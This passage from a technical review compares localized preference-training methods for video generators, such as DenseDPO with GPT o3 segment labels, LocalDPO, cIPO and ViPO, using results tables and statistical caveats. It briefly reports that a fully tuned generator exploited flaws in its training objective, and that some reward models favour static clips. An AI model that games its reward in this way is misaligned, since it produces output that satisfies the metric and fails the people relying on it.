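The group notes that reversing 40% of the labels did more harm than discarding half, and suggests that label quality may matter more than quantity. Cancellation between labels could also explain the result. At the start of training, a reversed label cancels an intact one, so reversing 40% leaves a net training signal equal to 20% of the labels. Discarding half leaves 50%, and reversing 20% leaves 60%. In the table, all three quality scores rise in the same order, from 40% reversed to half discarded to 20% reversed.

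Doubling the number of labels still improved quality, so the method had not reached its limit at 10,000 pairs. Dynamic degree differs by at most 1.3 points across all the variants, or about eight clips, which is too little to show much about motion. The evidence that segment labels help motion therefore comes mainly from the MotionBench comparison, which does not test these variants.

The group also tried segments of half a second and two seconds, with 5,000 pairs for each length. Shorter segments gave slightly better visual quality, with scores of 0.326 for half a second, 0.305 for one second and 0.291 for two seconds. But half-second labels take twice as much work as one-second labels. Labeling 10,000 pairs in one-second segments takes the same effort and gives 0.376, so labeling more pairs is the better use of a rater's time. Wu and colleagues suspect that half a second is too short to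 judge movement.

### Letting GPT o3 label the seconds

Short segments also make automatic labeling easier. The group gave OpenAI's reasoning model GPT o3 frames from both clips, sampled at eight per second, and asked which clip had fewer artifacts, such as extra fingers, melting objects or sudden disappearances. They told the model that the layout and motion were similar and that only details mattered. A question about artifacts alone would favor slow clips in independent pairs, but in a matched pair neither clip is much slower.

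GPT o3 judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the group recorded a tie if the two answers differed. Judging twice raised its accuracy on short segments by around 10%. To get a verdict on whole clips, the group either showed o3 all five seconds at once or took a majority vote of its verdicts on single seconds. The table shows how often each model agreed with people on pairs where people had picked a winner. LiFT is another reward model trained on human judgments.

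| Model | Whole clips | One-second segments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o3, majority of segments | 70.59% | 70.03% |
| VisionReward | 62.11% | 72.45% |
| VideoReward | 59.65% | 71.89% |
| LiFT | 55.45% | 65.03% |
| GPT o3, all five seconds at once | 53.45% | 70.03% |
| VideoScore | 51.23% | 61.23% |

GPT o3's accuracy of 53.45% on whole clips seems barely better than chance, but if its ties counted as misses, it was right more often than that when it did choose. Splitting the clips raised its accuracy to 70.59%, though this doesn't show that GPT o3 is the best labeler. VideoReward and VisionReward were slightly more accurate on one-second segments, and the group didn't try majority votes with them.

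The group then trained on automatic labels for pairs made from all 55,000 real videos. Again, the scores come from VisionReward on VideoJAM-bench:

| Labels and method | Match with the prompt | Visual quality | Temporal consistency | Dynamic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.680 |
| VisionReward, whole clips | 0.785 | 0.347 | 0.521 | 0.622 |
| GPT o3, whole clips | 0.759 | 0.284 | 0.506 | 0.621 |
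| GPT o3, segments | 0.842 | 0.368 | 0.598 | 0.672 |
| People, segments | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |

A generator trained on segment labels from GPT o3 came close to one trained on human segment labels, but its training used 5.5 times as many videos. It also beat a generator trained on whole-clip labels from VisionReward, even though VisionReward did the scoring and might have favored the generator trained on its own labels.

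Training on either set of automatic whole-clip labels lowered the dynamic score to about 0.62, even though the paired clips had matched motion. VisionReward is known to favor frozen copies, but GPT o3's labels led to the same drop. This is consistent with the idea that whole-clip training on matched pairs reduces motion somewhat, regardless of who provides the labels. Small differences in motion within the pairs could also explain the drop.

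GPT o3 recognized distorted faces and deformed limbs but failed to interpret complex movement such as tennis or cartwheels. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the one-second limit, because a cartwheel takes longer than that, and each second of a failed one might look plausible on its own. This limitation matters less in a matched pair, where the real video supplies the overall course of the movement. But it makes segment labels poorly suited to teaching a generator to complete an action.

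### Attempts by other groups

All of these results come from one private generator at Snap. Wu and colleagues' project page has sample videos but no code, labels or model weights. When the group tuned the whole network, training became unstable and the generator exploited flaws in the objective, so they trained only a small set of added weights and stopped early. The amount of motion a method preserves could depend on when training stops.

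Two later papers include a baseline called DenseDPO, and neither is a true replication. In *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors*, the open model Wan-VACE made both clips with guidance from a real video, as in the original, but a reward model scored the segments instead of people. The result was hardly distinguishable from ordinary DPO. On a score for how authentic the frames look, the untuned model had 0.804, ordinary DPO 0.810 and the DenseDPO baseline 0.819. Motion smoothness was 0.975 for both trained versions. (The prompts came from a dataset that is also called MotionBench but is not the one Wu and colleagues assembled.)

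The paper doesn't report dynamic degree, but raters chose the best of four clips for "motion dynamics". They chose the DenseDPO baseline and the untuned model 6.9% of the time each, ordinary DPO 20.7% and the paper's own method, cIPO, 65.5%. These percentages correspond to 2, 2, 6 and 19 out of 29 samples. The result is discouraging for DenseDPO, but it doesn't establish that DenseDPO does worse than ordinary DPO, because there were so few samples and only first choices were recorded.

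Huang and colleagues changed more of the original method in their comparison with LocalDPO. They generated the two clips from different random seeds and had VideoReward rank them frame by frame. Because the clips aren't matched, a frame of a dancer mid-turn may be compared with one of a dancer standing still. Imaging quality rose from 66.3 to 69.6 for CogVideoX-5B on VBench prompts, but only from 61.4 to 61.7 on the VideoJAM prompts, and by less than a point for two other generators. If the original method works because the clips line up, we would expect weak results here.

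cIPO offers some independent support for concentrating on short stretches of video. Its losing clip is a noised and restored copy of a real one, so it can measure how far the copy departs from the original in each frame. It then trains only on the unbroken stretch with the largest average difference. Compared with training on the whole clip, this raised the authenticity score from 0.862 to 0.876 and motion smoothness from 0.979 to 0.989. Authenticity also improved with two other ways of making the losing clip. No one has to label anything, but a large difference isn't always a fault. A leg that swings slightly later than in the real video can look perfectly natural and still produce one.

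### Marking the place as well as the time

A second of video with one bad hand still contains much that is fine. Wu and colleagues say they would ideally have a label for every pixel. LocalDPO comes close to this without raters because it creates the faults itself, so their locations are known.

The method draws a random closed shape on the first frame of a real video and moves and rotates the shape through the later frames. The generator then adds noise to the video, at a strength between 0.75 and 0.95, and redraws it. After each denoising step, the generator restores the original content outside the shape, with noise added to match that step. The finished copy is identical to the real video except inside the shape.

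The loss counts errors only inside the region and divides by its size, so small regions aren't at a disadvantage. Pairs with more noise count up to twice as much. LocalDPO also uses ordinary DPO on the whole clip and some plain training on the real videos, to keep the generator from neglecting the overall picture. Since the region runs through every frame, LocalDPO marks where a fault is more than when it occurs.

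Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Supplement of Mind the Generative Details* that random shapes can miss the faces and hands that viewers care about. In their user studies, people noticed better visual quality far more often than better motion. LocalDPO won 86% to 96% of comparisons on visual quality with the two CogVideoX models. On motion quality, across all three generators, it won 28% to 42%, lost 4% to 10% and tied the rest.

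These votes don't show whether the clips moved more or less, and the group doesn't report dynamic degree. The choice of real videos could increase or decrease motion. The search terms included "running" but also "slow motion", which Wu and colleagues had deliberately excluded, and a filter removed very shaky clips.

The earlier *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (2025) created losing examples by reversing entire real videos, shuffling their frames or adding noise. Reversal leaves the amount of motion unchanged, but shuffling usually increases it because objects jump between frames. When the loser is a shuffled video, the winner therefore usually moves less, and DPO could teach the model to avoid large movements as well as disorder.

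*Place-it-R1* (2026), a system for inserting objects into videos, has an easier task because it is given the location where the new object should appear. It uses a DPO loss for the whole video and adds another for the region and frames where the object should appear.

Finding faults in ordinary generated clips is harder. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for this in *CaC*. Fifty specialists marked when each fault occurred, what kind it was and where it appeared in each frame. The model first scans a whole clip at four frames per second for a suspicious stretch, then examines it at a higher frame rate and draws boxes around the fault. Unlike GPT o3 with its fixed seconds, it processes the whole action before focusing on a part. It judged 81.7% of test cases correctly, and using it as a reward reduced the faults in a generator's videos by 11.7%. Its categories cover distortions,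 garbled text, faulty motion and violations of physics, but not missing motion, so a clean, nearly static clip should pass.

*Diffusion-APO* instead has its ranking model give a reason for each choice. One of the four possible reasons is that the clip has fewer distortions, and another is that the distortions are comparable but it has richer motion. Motion can therefore decide between clips with comparable distortions, but a static clip may still beat a livelier one with a distorted hand.

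One paper on a localized method, *Seeing What Matters* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2025), does report how much its clips move. Its method, ViPO, uses reinforcement learning, with VideoReward scoring eight clips per prompt. Ordinarily, every part of a clip gets the same credit or blame for its score. ViPO multiplies that credit or blame by a map of visually important regions, which a separate vision network computes for each frame. The map can locate a dancer, for example, but it doesn't show which parts of the clip are faulty.

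With Wan2.1, dynamic degree fell from 52.77 to 45.83 under ordinary reinforcement learning but rose to 63.89 with ViPO. If these percentages come from 72 clips, as the values suggest, the counts are 38, 33 and 46. At that sample size, ViPO's lead over ordinary reinforcement learning is of borderline statistical significance, and its gain over the untuned generator could be due to chance.
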